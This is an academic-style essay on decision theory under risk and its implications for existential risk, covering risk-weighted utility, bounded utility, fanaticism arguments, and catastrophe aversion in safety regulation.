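REU = u(x₁) + Σₖ₌₂ⁿ r(P(at least xₖ))·[u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₋₁)]

The sum starts with the utility of the option's worst outcome, which is the guaranteed minimum. It then adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The *risk function* r rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability. In this theory, r represents a person's considered view about how far to trade a better worst case for a better best case, separate from how much the person values each outcome.

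Suppose a technology has a 99% chance of a benefit of 100 and a 1% chance of a loss of 5,000. Its expected value is 99 − 50, or +49. With r(p) = p², the score is:

−5,000 + 0.99² × 5,100 ≈ −1.5

Adopting the technology is better than forgoing it by expected value but slightly worse by risk-weighted score, although both calculations use the same probabilities and values. The results differ because risk weighting raises the weight of the loss from 1% to 1.99%.

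With r(p) = p², the worst outcome never gets a weight more than twice its probability. The weights of rare good outcomes change much more. A one-in-a-million chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of about two in a million, but the same chance of the best outcome gets a weight of one in a trillion. That weight still isn't zero, so the stranger in Pascal's Mugging could still persuade the victim by promising more.

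Buchak's theory faces an objection about series of choices. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who twice chooses between two nature reserves. Each time, one reserve offers 49 new species for certain, and the other offers 100 or none, depending on whether the migration has started. If Sheila is cautious, she takes the sure 49 twice and sees 98 species. But one of the risky reserves offers 100 species if the migration has started and the other offers 100 if it hasn't, so choosing both would have guaranteed her 100.

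Pettigrew replies that if Sheila knows about both choices in advance, she can foresee this and choose both risky reserves. If she doesn't, the bad result is no more a sign of irrationality than the losses that can follow when someone changes their mind after learning something new. This is less reassuring for a government whose departments manage separate risks without consulting each other, because their caution could leave the public worse off whatever happens.

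### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), Pettigrew shows that a rule that gives the worst outcomes extra weight can favour hastening extinction, because some possible futures are worse than extinction. Such a rule might be expected to favour preventing extinction because analyses usually treat it as the worst outcome.

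Pettigrew's model has four futures, valued in years of extremely happy life. The last column gives their weights under the risk function r(p) = p^1.5. Someone with this risk function is only moderately cautious. A birdwatcher this cautious would value a coin toss between 100 new species and none about as highly as a guaranteed 35.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
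| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Under expected value, the happy future matters 100 times as much as the miserable one. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and spreading that probability proportionally among the other futures, adds the equivalent of about a billion happy years of life. With the adjusted weights, the miserable future matters nearly five times as much as the happy one, so humanity's survival is a bad gamble. The theory ranks a charity that works towards a painless end to humanity above doing nothing, and doing nothing above a charity that prevents extinction.

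Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on this. He addresses the argument to people who value outcomes by total happiness and conclude that preventing extinction should be a priority, and he is undecided about which of its assumptions to reject.

The ranking doesn't depend on the chance of extinction, which Pettigrew varies from 0 to 1, or on how much a donation changes that chance. It is much more sensitive to the value and probability of the two extreme futures. With an exponent of 1.5, preventing extinction ranks first if the happy future is three times as valuable as he assumes, perhaps because its art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give, or if the chance of the miserable future is one in 30 million instead of one in 10 million.

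The absolute size of these probabilities also matters. If the happy and miserable futures had chances of 1% and 0.01%, their ratio would be the same as before, but the theory would favour preventing extinction, because a 1% chance keeps much more of its weight than a one-in-100,000 chance does. Pettigrew's result therefore relies on a very good long future being extremely unlikely. The more cautious people are, the more valuable the happy future must be to reverse the ranking. With an exponent of 2, it would have to be about 900 times as valuable in the original model.

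Tail discounting can also be applied to the same four futures. Ignoring the most extreme one in 10,000 of probability at each end removes both the happy and the miserable extreme, which leaves extinction and the mediocre future. Preventing extinction is then clearly better, but lowering its chance by one in 100,000 is worth about a million happy years of life instead of a billion.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) accept the model for the sake of argument and question the choice of charities. Someone who fears a miserable future could work against its causes directly, for example by making permanent totalitarianism less likely. For any given cut in the chance of a miserable future, moving that probability to a good future is better than moving it to extinction, whatever a person's attitude to risk. They also doubt that humanity would ever end voluntarily.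 The violent events that might end it, such as a great war, would also make a miserable future more likely.

They find another oddity in the theory. Suppose all civilisations share one fate, with a 30% chance of becoming dystopias worth −100 each and a 70% chance of becoming utopias worth 100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. With r(p) = p², a planet's future scores −2, so a risk-averse humanity would choose extinction. But humanity could first wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of success and would let it stop civilisation from arising on a second planet. If humanity chooses extinction at once, the second planet still faces the gamble and the total score is −2. If humanity waits, the score is −15.5.

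Waiting carries no extra danger, and it might prevent a gamble that is unacceptable under the theory. The score falls because the new middle outcome cuts the weight of utopia by about three quarters, from 0.49 to 0.12, but cuts the weight of dystopia by only about half, from 0.51 to 0.28.

### Whose attitude to risk?

So far the argument applies only to risk-averse donors. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by describing eight hikers roped together below a dangerous climb. Five would go on and three would turn back, but the leader has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a person who exposes others to harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Many future people will probably be cautious, so even a bold donor may have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

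Buchak defends the stronger principle that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose as if it were the most cautious reasonable one. Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. This corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6, so 1.5 is well within the limit.

In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) objects that Pettigrew combines people's attitudes in a way that doesn't respect them. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok can each have 5 units of welfare for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. Both have the risk function p², so each values the toss at 2.75 and prefers the sure 5. But the toss guarantees a total of 11 instead of 10. Pettigrew's method merges everyone's attitudes into a single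 risk function and applies it to total welfare, so it chooses the toss, which neither wants.

Pettigrew anticipates such cases and replies that any plausible theory for maximising total welfare would choose the option that is certain to have the larger total. Mogensen accepts this but argues that a planner who overrides what everyone wants can't claim to do so out of respect for their attitudes to risk.

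The planner could instead work out each person's own risk-weighted welfare and add up the results, which favours the sure 5. Someone who cares only about total welfare can't accept this method, because it sometimes chooses an option whose total is certain to be lower. It is also hard to apply to people who might never exist, since on Mogensen's view they have no level of welfare, not even zero, in outcomes where they don't exist. Counting only people who are certain to exist would leave out almost everyone in the distant future.

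Mogensen considers a repair that scores each possible population separately and then combines the scores. In an example with three equally likely outcomes, adding one person with a life worth living to one outcome lowers the total score from 6.7 to 4.6, although nobody is worse off.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise the related problem that choices made today can affect how cautious future people will be. They imagine a parent who can have a child now, with even odds of a very happy or very unhappy life, or a different child later, whose life is certain to be satisfactory. The first child would grow up cautious and the second would grow up bold. Whichever child is born, the parent should have chosen the other one, judged by that child's attitude to risk. They also explain the hikers differently, arguing that the leader should turn back because people shouldn't expose others to serious harm without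 their consent.

These replies seriously weaken the claim that everyone must defer to cautious future people. They do not undermine the narrower argument about donors who are cautious themselves. That argument depends on the probabilities in the model and on the options available.

### Aversion to bad outcomes and to making no difference

*Causes and uncertainty*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compared work on existential risk with work on global health and animal welfare under several alternatives to expected value. Aversion to bad outcomes strengthened the case for reducing existential risk, while aversion to making no difference and aversion to ambiguous probabilities weakened it.

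The first two can give very different answers even with the same risk function. Take one of the 1,000 projects described earlier, which lowers the risk of extinction from 10% by a thousandth of a percentage point. Counting only the 8.3 billion people alive today, it saves 83,000 lives in expectation. Applying r(p) = p² to how the world turns out makes the project worth 149,000 lives, because it makes the worst outcome less likely. Applying the same function to the difference the donor makes squares the one-in-100,000 chance of success, so the project is worth less than saving one person for certain.

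A donor who is averse to making no difference also values projects differently depending on how many they consider at once. All 1,000 projects together have a 1% chance of preventing extinction. The donor values them at 830,000 lives as a package, but at only 830 when scoring each one separately and adding up the results.

The first finding seems to contradict Pettigrew, who also uses Buchak's theory. The two agree if extinction is the worst outcome that matters, as when the donor counts only lives saved. Once the model includes a possible long future worse than extinction, the same aversion to bad outcomes can count against survival. Rethink Priorities also notes that this aversion makes people less willing to back projects with a tiny chance of an astronomically good result. Under expected value, much of the value of survival comes from the chance of such a result.

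When Rethink Priorities counted only the next few generations and assumed no risk aversion, it found that existential-risk work was probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health work, and about as cost-effective as work for animals. This makes the case for existential-risk work weaker than its supporters often assume. Projects with high expected value but a low chance of success probably fared worse under some of the risk-averse rules.

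A donor who is averse to ambiguity marks down an action when its expected value varies widely across the probabilities that the evidence allows. In the outbreak example, the chance of extinction varied enormously with the tail exponent, so such a donor would mark down work to prevent extinction. Weitzman, however, treated the same kind of ignorance as a reason to spend more on protection.

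## Capping value, and the cost of every rule for tiny chances

Economists who want to avoid fanaticism often keep every probability at its full weight and limit the values instead. They use a *bounded utility* function, which keeps the value of every outcome, however good or bad, within fixed limits. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, calls this the orthodox reply to fanaticism but argues against it. Millner's utility functions limited how bad poverty could be, but a limit is harder to defend when the outcomes are numbers of lives.

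### Why utility might need a limit

Logarithmic utility makes the expected utility of the St. Petersburg game finite, but only because the prize merely doubles with each toss. If the casino paid about $7, $55, $2,981, $8.9 million and so on, the logarithms of the prizes would be 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each possible number of tosses would then add 1 to the expected utility, so the total would be infinite. The mathematician Karl Menger observed in 1934 that such a game can be constructed for any utility function without an upper limit, because some prize always has a utility of at least 2, another of at least 4, and so on. The outbreak that doubles daily, with a 50% daily chance of containment, has the same structure if the population is unlimited.

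Such games break continuity, one of the axioms behind expected utility. Suppose a game that saves lives has infinite expected utility. Playing it is better than saving 10 people for certain, which is better than saving nobody. Continuity requires some gamble between playing the game and saving nobody to be exactly as good as saving the 10. But even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing has infinite expected utility, so every such gamble is better than saving the 10. To keep continuity, a theory must either exclude these games or limit utility.

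Refusing to calculate the expected utility of such gambles is not enough to exclude them. A version of the game that pays nothing after 1,000 tosses has an expected utility of 1,000, and the full game never pays less. The same reasoning holds for any number of tosses, so the full game is better than any finite prize, including every prize it can pay. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, strangely, a player would give up whatever she has just won to play again, even though the second game is no better than the first. The remaining option is to deny that anyone could face such a gamble. That is reasonable for casinos but harder to maintain about the distant future, where a small chance of unlimited growth can produce the same kind of distribution.

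### A bounded function in numbers

Let V be the number of lives worth living minus the number not worth living, in billions. One bounded function is:

U(V) = V / (1 + |V|)

One bounded utility function approaches 1 as the world gets better and −1 as it gets worse, but never reaches either. The first billion good lives add 0.5 to utility, the eleventh billion adds 0.008, and the hundred-and-first adds 0.0001. Bad lives lower utility in the same pattern.

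How bad extinction is therefore depends on how many other lives the analyst counts. If the analyst counts only the 10 billion people who would die, their deaths lower total value by 0.91. If the analyst also counts 90 billion others, such as past people or beings on other planets, the same deaths lower it by only 0.0011. The ranking of options can change too. In an empty world, a sure gain of a billion lives is better than a 50% chance of gaining three billion, with an expected value of 0.5 against 0.375. In a world that already has 10 billion lives, the gamble is better, with an expected gain in value of 0.0097 against 0.0076.

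An analyst could apply the function to deaths alone, so that a billion deaths score −0.5 and eight billion score −0.89. An even chance of eight billion deaths scores −0.44, which is a better score than a billion deaths for certain. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on badness, since further years of suffering don't seem to matter any less when there have already been many.

Barrett gives a stranger case. Suppose someone is almost certain that the world contains 10 billion people, but thinks there is a one-in-10¹⁸ chance that they are alone in it. One option adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the 10 billion people exist, and the other adds a single life if the person is alone. If 10 billion lives are close enough to the limit on value, the second option is better, even though it replaces a nearly certain, enormous gain with a tiny chance of a tiny one.

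A defender could say that every life has the same value and that the curve only expresses caution about risk, but the caution would have to be extreme. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is close enough to the limit, someone with this curve would refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years in exchange for one more second of misery on tails.

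### Fifty thousand swaps

Rules that discount small probabilities have different drawbacks from bounded utility, and Beckstead and Thomas prove that every rule has serious ones. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 99.8%, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by 10 and the chance of winning by 0.999, so the expected number of years rises almost tenfold. After 693 swaps the chance is just under one half, and after 50,000 it is below one in 10²¹.

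| Rule | Swaps accepted | Final prize | Chance of getting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear expected value | 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |
| Risk weighting with r(p) = p² | 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |
| Bounded utility, years/(1 + years) | 3 | 1,000 years | 99.7% |
| Ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000 | 9,205 | 10⁹'²⁰⁵ years | just over 1 in 10,000 |

Risk weighting doesn't change the choice here, because each swap still multiplies the score by 9.98. The person with bounded utility stops at 1,000 years because no prize, however long, could make up for the next 0.1% fall in probability. The person who ignores small chances refuses the last 40,795 swaps, but by then has already traded a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death.

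The general proof uses two definitions. A rule is *timid* if at some point even a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however strictly one defines "slight". A rule is *reckless* if, for any sure prize and any chance above zero, there is some larger prize such that having that chance of winning it is better than the sure prize. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism.

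If a rule isn't timid, there is some small size of cut in probability that a larger prize can always compensate for. We can start with a sure prize, cut its probability by that much, and raise the prize until the new gamble is better. Repeating this a finite number of times brings the probability down to any level above zero. If preferences are transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure prize, so the rule is reckless.

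Linear expected value is therefore reckless, while bounded utility and probability discounting are timid. The third possibility is to give up transitivity and accept every swap while still preferring the first ticket to the last. A person with those preferences would pay to make each swap and then pay again to get the first ticket back. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, but think their result makes it somewhat more credible.

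The same argument applies to harms, which are more relevant to extinction. Under a rule that is reckless about harms, any amount of certain suffering is worth accepting to remove a tiny chance of sufficiently greater suffering. Under a timid rule, a slightly higher chance of suffering is sometimes not worth accepting, even if it would make the suffering vastly smaller.

### What timid and reckless rules cost

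Timid rules can reject what look like obvious improvements. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Beckstead and Thomas change it so that a win saves 10,000 people in 99% of cases and 999 in the rest. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, a win saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people in 99% of cases and nobody in the rest. If a rule is timid about the fall from 10% to 9.9% in the chance of saving anyone, the final raffle is no better than the original, so the rule must reject at least one change. That means turning down ten times as many lives in 99% of winning cases to avoid losing one life in the other 1%.

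Even bounded utility can favor benefits that are very unlikely to materialize. In one hypothetical utopia, historians record a similarly happy past but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. If the records are right, the world is already close to the upper limit on value, so a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. It could therefore be better to choose a benefit that goes to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

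Infinite value creates a problem for reckless rules. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize is better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who must choose between building a utopia and looking for a way to achieve infinite value, which they are almost certain is impossible. If they were reckless, they would probably keep funding the search for as long as they had any doubt that it was impossible.

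In practice, people who care about infinite value and people who care only about finite value might both try to protect civilisation's long-term survival, since survivors would be best placed to find infinite value if it exists. But a reckless person's main reason to prevent climate change might be the tiny chance that someone later achieves infinite value, rather than the harm to the generations who would live through it.

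Recklessness is also hard to avoid. Suppose a person is unsure which moral theory is right, treats that uncertainty like any other, and prefers one option to another whenever it is better according to some theory she takes seriously and worse according to none. Harsanyi's theorem, applied to moral theories instead of people, then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so even a 1% credence in total utilitarianism makes her reckless. Beckstead and Thomas say that this could equally count against handling moral uncertainty this way.

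### Lives that no choice can affect

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues for accepting fanaticism despite the intuition against it. Suppose $2,000 could either save one person from malaria or pay for research with a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson is inclined to save the one person, but argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

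Part of the case for fanaticism is that if saving one person for certain is better than a given gamble, multiplying every number of lives by a thousand shouldn't reverse the ranking. Bounded utility allows such reversals. Under the function above, a 50% chance of adding three million lives to an empty world is better than adding one million for certain, but a 50% chance of adding three billion is worse than adding one billion for certain. Probability thresholds avoid this, but they can make a trivial benefit whose probability is just above the threshold at least as good as an astronomical one whose probability is just below it.

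A harder problem for opponents of fanaticism involves people whom the choice doesn't affect. Barrett illustrates it with a choice between saving one person for certain and a 20% chance of saving 1,000. A real long shot would have much worse odds, but 20% keeps the table small. The five states are equally likely, and the background is the number of good lives somewhere else:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
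|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Background plus the sure life | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Background plus the long shot | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both options have a 20% chance of each total from 1 to 4. The remaining 20% chance is of a total of 1,000 with the long shot and 5 with the sure life, so the long shot stochastically dominates. With a million states, the same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance. Anyone who respects stochastic dominance, but would choose the sure life if there were no background, must switch to the long shot because of lives she can't affect.

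Wilkinson places those lives in ancient Egypt. The better choice today would then depend on how uncertain we are about the lives of people who died thousands of years ago. Wilkinson finds this harder to accept than fanaticism.

This objection relies on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected lives to two options can't change which one is better. Russell (2021) shows in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that fanatics can't rely on separability in general either. If only the number of lives matters, separability contradicts stochastic dominance whether or not fanaticism is true.

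The proof starts with a St. Petersburg game that creates w lives, where w is 2, 4, 8 and so on. Two other games, X and Y, use the same tosses and a bonus coin:

| Bonus coin | X creates | Y creates | X and Y together create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 2w − 1 | 2w |
| Tails | 2w − 1 | 1 | 2w |

X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. The original game has the same probabilities but creates one more life in each case, so it is better than either. By separability, playing the original both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there. But in every state, both pairs create the same number of lives, twice what a single play of the original creates.

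Fanatics could limit separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the argument from the first table would still work. But the reason for believing in separability was that unaffected lives are irrelevant, and Russell can't see why that should hold only for finite gambles. Opponents of fanaticism can keep separability in full by giving each region of the universe its own bounded utility and adding up the results. The drawback is that a galaxy can become so full of good lives that no improvement there would make up for a large loss here.

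### When more knowledge would reverse a choice

In the argument Wilkinson considers strongest, the unaffected lives are in the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists still have much to discover. Suppose an opponent of fanaticism thinks the long shot is no better than the sure life once the background is known, whatever it is. If she has enough of the right kind of uncertainty about the background, stochastic dominance still requires her to prefer the long shot today. She knows that years of study would lead her to give up that preference, whatever she discovered, but she can't give it up without doing the research. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational.

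The principle behind this complaint is that if one option would be no better than another under every possible answer to a question, it is no better before anyone knows the answer. Russell proves that this principle, combined with stochastic dominance, rules out fanaticism. The proof compares two independent St. Petersburg games, the second of which yields one more life than the first if both end on the same toss. A fanatic values the first game above any finite number of lives. The first game is therefore better than whatever number of lives the second turns out to yield, so by the principle the second game is no better beforehand. But the second game stochastically dominates the first, so Wilkinson's premises can't all be true.

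Fanatics would need a weaker principle, and Russell finds one that partly helps them, which applies only to questions with finitely many answers. It implies fanaticism about gains or about losses when combined with stochastic dominance, the requirement that known background lives make no difference, and some technical assumptions. The function U(n) = −2^(−n), where n is the number of good lives minus the number of bad ones, shows why. Adding 10 good lives to every outcome divides every utility by 1,024 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Good lives can never raise utility above zero, but each additional bad life makes it twice as negative. Utility is about −1 million at n = −20 and about −1.1 trillion at n = −40, so a one-in-a-million chance of 40 bad lives is worse than 20 for certain.

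Russell leaves open whether fanaticism is true and rejects only the claim that these general principles support it. The principles tend to count against it, though restricted versions count in its favour.

### Small changes to a large risk

Most of the long shots so far have offered a tiny chance of success where failure was otherwise certain. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that decisions about existential risk are rarely like this. A project might lower the risk of human extinction from 10% to 9.999%, for example, and the usual remedies for fanaticism can fail in such cases.

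Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and survival would lead to 10 trillion good lives and extinction to none. With the bounded function V/(1 + |V|), where V is measured in billions of good lives, cutting the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point adds about 0.00001 to expected utility. Adding 10,000 good lives for certain adds 0.000001, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that there would be no others. If the risk were 1%, the cut in risk would add the same amount as before, but the extra lives would add a tenth as much. The bounded function therefore favours the tiny change in probability, and does so more strongly the safer the world is. Tail discounting has a similar problem, because a 10% chance of extinction is too large to fall in the ignored tail.

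A thorough opponent of fanaticism would have to say that, for some fixed improvement and some small probability, improving every possible outcome is always better than moving that much probability from a bad outcome to a good one. Tarsney proves that this leads to a cycle. The table shows the proof for a probability of one third, with each number counting improvements over a common starting point:

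| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

B is A with four improvements taken from one state and one then added to every state. The opponent of fanaticism accepts that trade, so she prefers B to A, and for the same reason she prefers C to B and D to C. But D is worse than A in every state. If the probability were one in a million, the table would need a million states and the cycle a million steps.

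To avoid this, she would have to accept circular preferences, deny that a guaranteed better outcome is preferable to a guaranteed worse one, or claim that some outcome is so good that nothing could improve it. Tarsney considers all three much less plausible than giving up the general rule against fanaticism.

This doesn't make fanaticism true. If people must rank every pair of options transitively, the table shows that they must sometimes refuse the sure improvement, which is a weak form of fanaticism. But Tarsney is inclined to reject completeness, the requirement to rank every pair, so a person may have no preference between a sure improvement and a small change in probability. That person can choose the sure improvement repeatedly, as long as she treats each choice as a preference and stops before the choices form a cycle. This view avoids both extremes, but it gives a government little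 help in dividing a budget between health care and preventing extinction, since it could permit prioritizing either.

### Ignoring small chances of making a difference

Barrett keeps transitivity and rejects the premise that a large enough prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability. On this view, the premise holds only while the probability stays above a negligible level. The boundary is vague, like the number of grains that make a heap. No single swap of tickets seems to cross it, but 50,000 swaps together still could.

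Barrett is most attracted to a rule that ignores tiny chances of making an enormous difference. Suppose a donation could either save 1,000 people for certain or pay for research with a one-in-10¹⁸ chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. Tail discounting favours saving the 1,000. But if there is a 1% chance of 10²⁷ lives whatever the donor does, that outcome is no longer in the tail, and tail discounting favours the research, which has an expected gain of a billion lives. Barrett's rule favours saving the 1,000 in both cases, because it counts only what the donation changes.

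The rule also makes distant lives irrelevant, but it violates stochastic dominance. A person who preferred the sure life in the five-state table would keep that preference even though the long shot gives a better distribution of totals. Barrett thinks this violation is acceptable but acknowledges that others may not.

Ignoring small changes in probability can also lead someone to pay, over a series of choices, to end up where he began. Suppose a man ignores changes of up to 5 percentage points and is certain to receive $1 million. He pays a little to switch to a 95% chance of the million plus a sure $50, then pays again for a 90% chance plus a sure $100. His chance is now 10 points lower than at the start, a difference he doesn't ignore, so he pays a third time to return to the certain million.

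Barrett replies that fanatics can lose even more. A fanatic with a ticket for one St. Petersburg game would pay a little to exchange it for a ticket to another with slightly higher prizes. After seeing the second game's result, she would pay any finite amount to get the first ticket back. This is a fair answer to fanatics who claim to be more consistent. But they lose this way only if a game offers unlimited prizes, whereas a series of small risks is enough to produce the losses under Barrett's rule.

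Suppose a government ignores changes in probability below one in 10,000. It approves 2,000 technologies one at a time, each with a small, certain benefit and a one-in-20,000 risk of extinction. It ignores the risk every time, because it compares each new technology with a world that already includes the risks from earlier approvals. By the end, the total risk of extinction is 9.5%. Barrett mentions that people can avoid this problem by committing to the best sequence of choices at the start, but to do that the government would have to assess all 2,000 technologies together.

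## Whether one great loss is worse than many small ones

A bounded utility function makes each further death count for less once the toll is high. Safety engineers have long debated the opposite idea, that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 deaths in separate ones. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) define *catastrophe aversion* as preferring the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same expected number, and *catastrophe acceptance* as preferring the more spread-out one. Both attitudes require giving up only the assumption that each death counts the same.

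### Raising the death toll to a power

The simplest way to express either attitude is to score an accident that kills N people as N^α (N to the power alpha). *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) reports that most proposals for measuring the social cost of accidents used some function of N^α, commonly with α above 1.

One certain death scores 1 whatever α is, while a one-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths scores 0.001 × 1,000^α. The last column shows what the same rule implies for extinction.

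| α | One certain death | 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths | Chance of 8.3 billion deaths that scores the same as one certain death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 8.3 billion |
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 7 × 10¹⁹ |

A higher α also fattens the tail. If the chance of more than n deaths falls as n^(−a), then:

P(N^α > s) = P(N > s^(1/α)) ∝ s^(−a/α)

The tail exponent of the score is therefore a/α, so squaring the death toll halves the exponent. In the outbreak with a tail exponent of 1, extinction accounted for 5% of the expected deaths, but it accounts for half of the expected score when α = 2. An analyst who squares deaths relies much more on the part of the curve with the least evidence.

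### Limit lines for dangerous installations

Regulators build catastrophe aversion into their rules with frequency–fatality lines. An engineer plots the yearly chance that an installation kills at least n people against n, on logarithmic axes, and checks whether the curve stays below a straight limit line. A textbook chapter, TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, gives the general formula:

P(N ≥ n) ≤ C/n^α

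C sets the height of the line and α sets its slope. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If α is 2, it must be 100 times rarer, a standard the textbook calls risk averse.

The Dutch line for chemical plants and similar installations has C = 0.001 and α = 2. It allows a yearly chance of one in 100,000 of killing at least 10 people, one in 10 million of killing at least 100, and one in a billion of killing at least 1,000. Extended to 8.3 billion deaths, it would allow a yearly chance of about 1.5 in 10²³, a level of safety that no engineer could demonstrate for any technology.

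Rheinberger and Treich cite a proof that following a limit line means judging each option by the point where its curve is worst relative to the line, so the risks of accidents of different sizes are never added up. Suppose one plant's only risk is a two-in-10-million yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people. It fails the Dutch test. A second plant whose curve stays just below the line at every size from 10 to 10,000 deaths passes, although it has about ten times as many expected deaths. When deaths are squared, its expected score is also about seven times the first plant's, so even someone who fully accepts α = 2 should consider it more dangerous.

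In practice, the Dutch line was a guide. Gemeenteblad's *Gezamenlijke Beleidsnotitie Externe Veiligheid voor ODRU-gemeenten* (2026), a policy note for municipalities around Utrecht, explains that crossing it led officials to discuss protective measures. Under the law in force since January 2024, municipalities must still consider the risk of ten or more people dying together, but they no longer have to calculate it within the zones the law sets around hazardous sites. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020) reports that an evaluation found the curves didn't match how officials and citizens think about risk.

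Dutch policy has also been inconsistent about large death tolls. The thesis *How safe is safe enough?* points out that the industrial lines give large death tolls extra weight, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences value deaths linearly. A separate proposal for flood safety, described by TU Delft, adds three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths. Under that rule, a one-in-10,000 chance of 100 deaths is about ten times as bad as a one-in-100 chance of one death. Squaring the number of deaths would make it 100 times as bad, and a linear count would make the two equal.

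### What the number of deaths leaves out

Slovic and colleagues argued that regulators should abandon such formulas, whatever the exponent. Their main reason was that an accident causing little direct harm can have enormous consequences if it makes people think future accidents are more likely or more serious.

Suppose a bus crash kills 30 people, and a leak from a new kind of laboratory kills one. People learn almost nothing new about buses from the crash. Because of the leak, experts raise their estimate of the yearly chance of a leak that kills 10,000 people from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The expected number of deaths each year from such a leak rises from 1 to 100, and the laboratories may have to close. A function of the number of deaths alone can rank the leak as worse than the crash only if it ranks one death as worse than 30.

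The objection is convincing, but it doesn't count against a linear sum. An analyst can add the harm from closures, new rules and public alarm as separate terms. But the analyst shouldn't add the 99 extra expected deaths to the harm from the leak, because the leak revealed a danger that already existed. Extinction has no value as a signal, since nobody would be left to learn from it. Any warning has to come from smaller accidents, which is a reason to take a near miss more seriously than its death toll alone would justify.

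Two cases in Rheinberger and Treich's article concern people who might die together. The US president and vice president don't share a plane, because the country needs one of them to survive. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly, knowing that one of the four planes is defective but not which one. He thought they should fly together. Each person has a one-in-four chance of dying either way, but flying together almost removes the chance that some will be left to mourn the others. With α = 2, separate planes score 1 and a shared plane scores 4, so the rule favors separate planes. Separating the leaders and keeping the family together both seem sensible, but no single exponent supports both choices.

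The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that losing 200 million Americans would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. A linear sum can give the same result if it includes later losses. The deaths of two-thirds of a country's people would probably destroy the hospitals, farms and government that the survivors depend on, so the total harm would rise faster than the initial death toll. Applying an exponent to the death toll is at best a rough substitute for counting those later losses.

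### What people choose

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in 1975 that the public seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rarer, severe ones. Rheinberger and Treich checked this belief against studies that asked people to choose on behalf of others. They list 19 results about deaths, of which 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed.

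In one of these studies, from 1995, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When participants had to allocate a safety budget, 23% preferred to spend it preventing large accidents. Rheinberger's own 2010 study of road accidents estimated an exponent of 0.84. At that value, a crash that kills 100 people is about as bad as 48 separate deaths.

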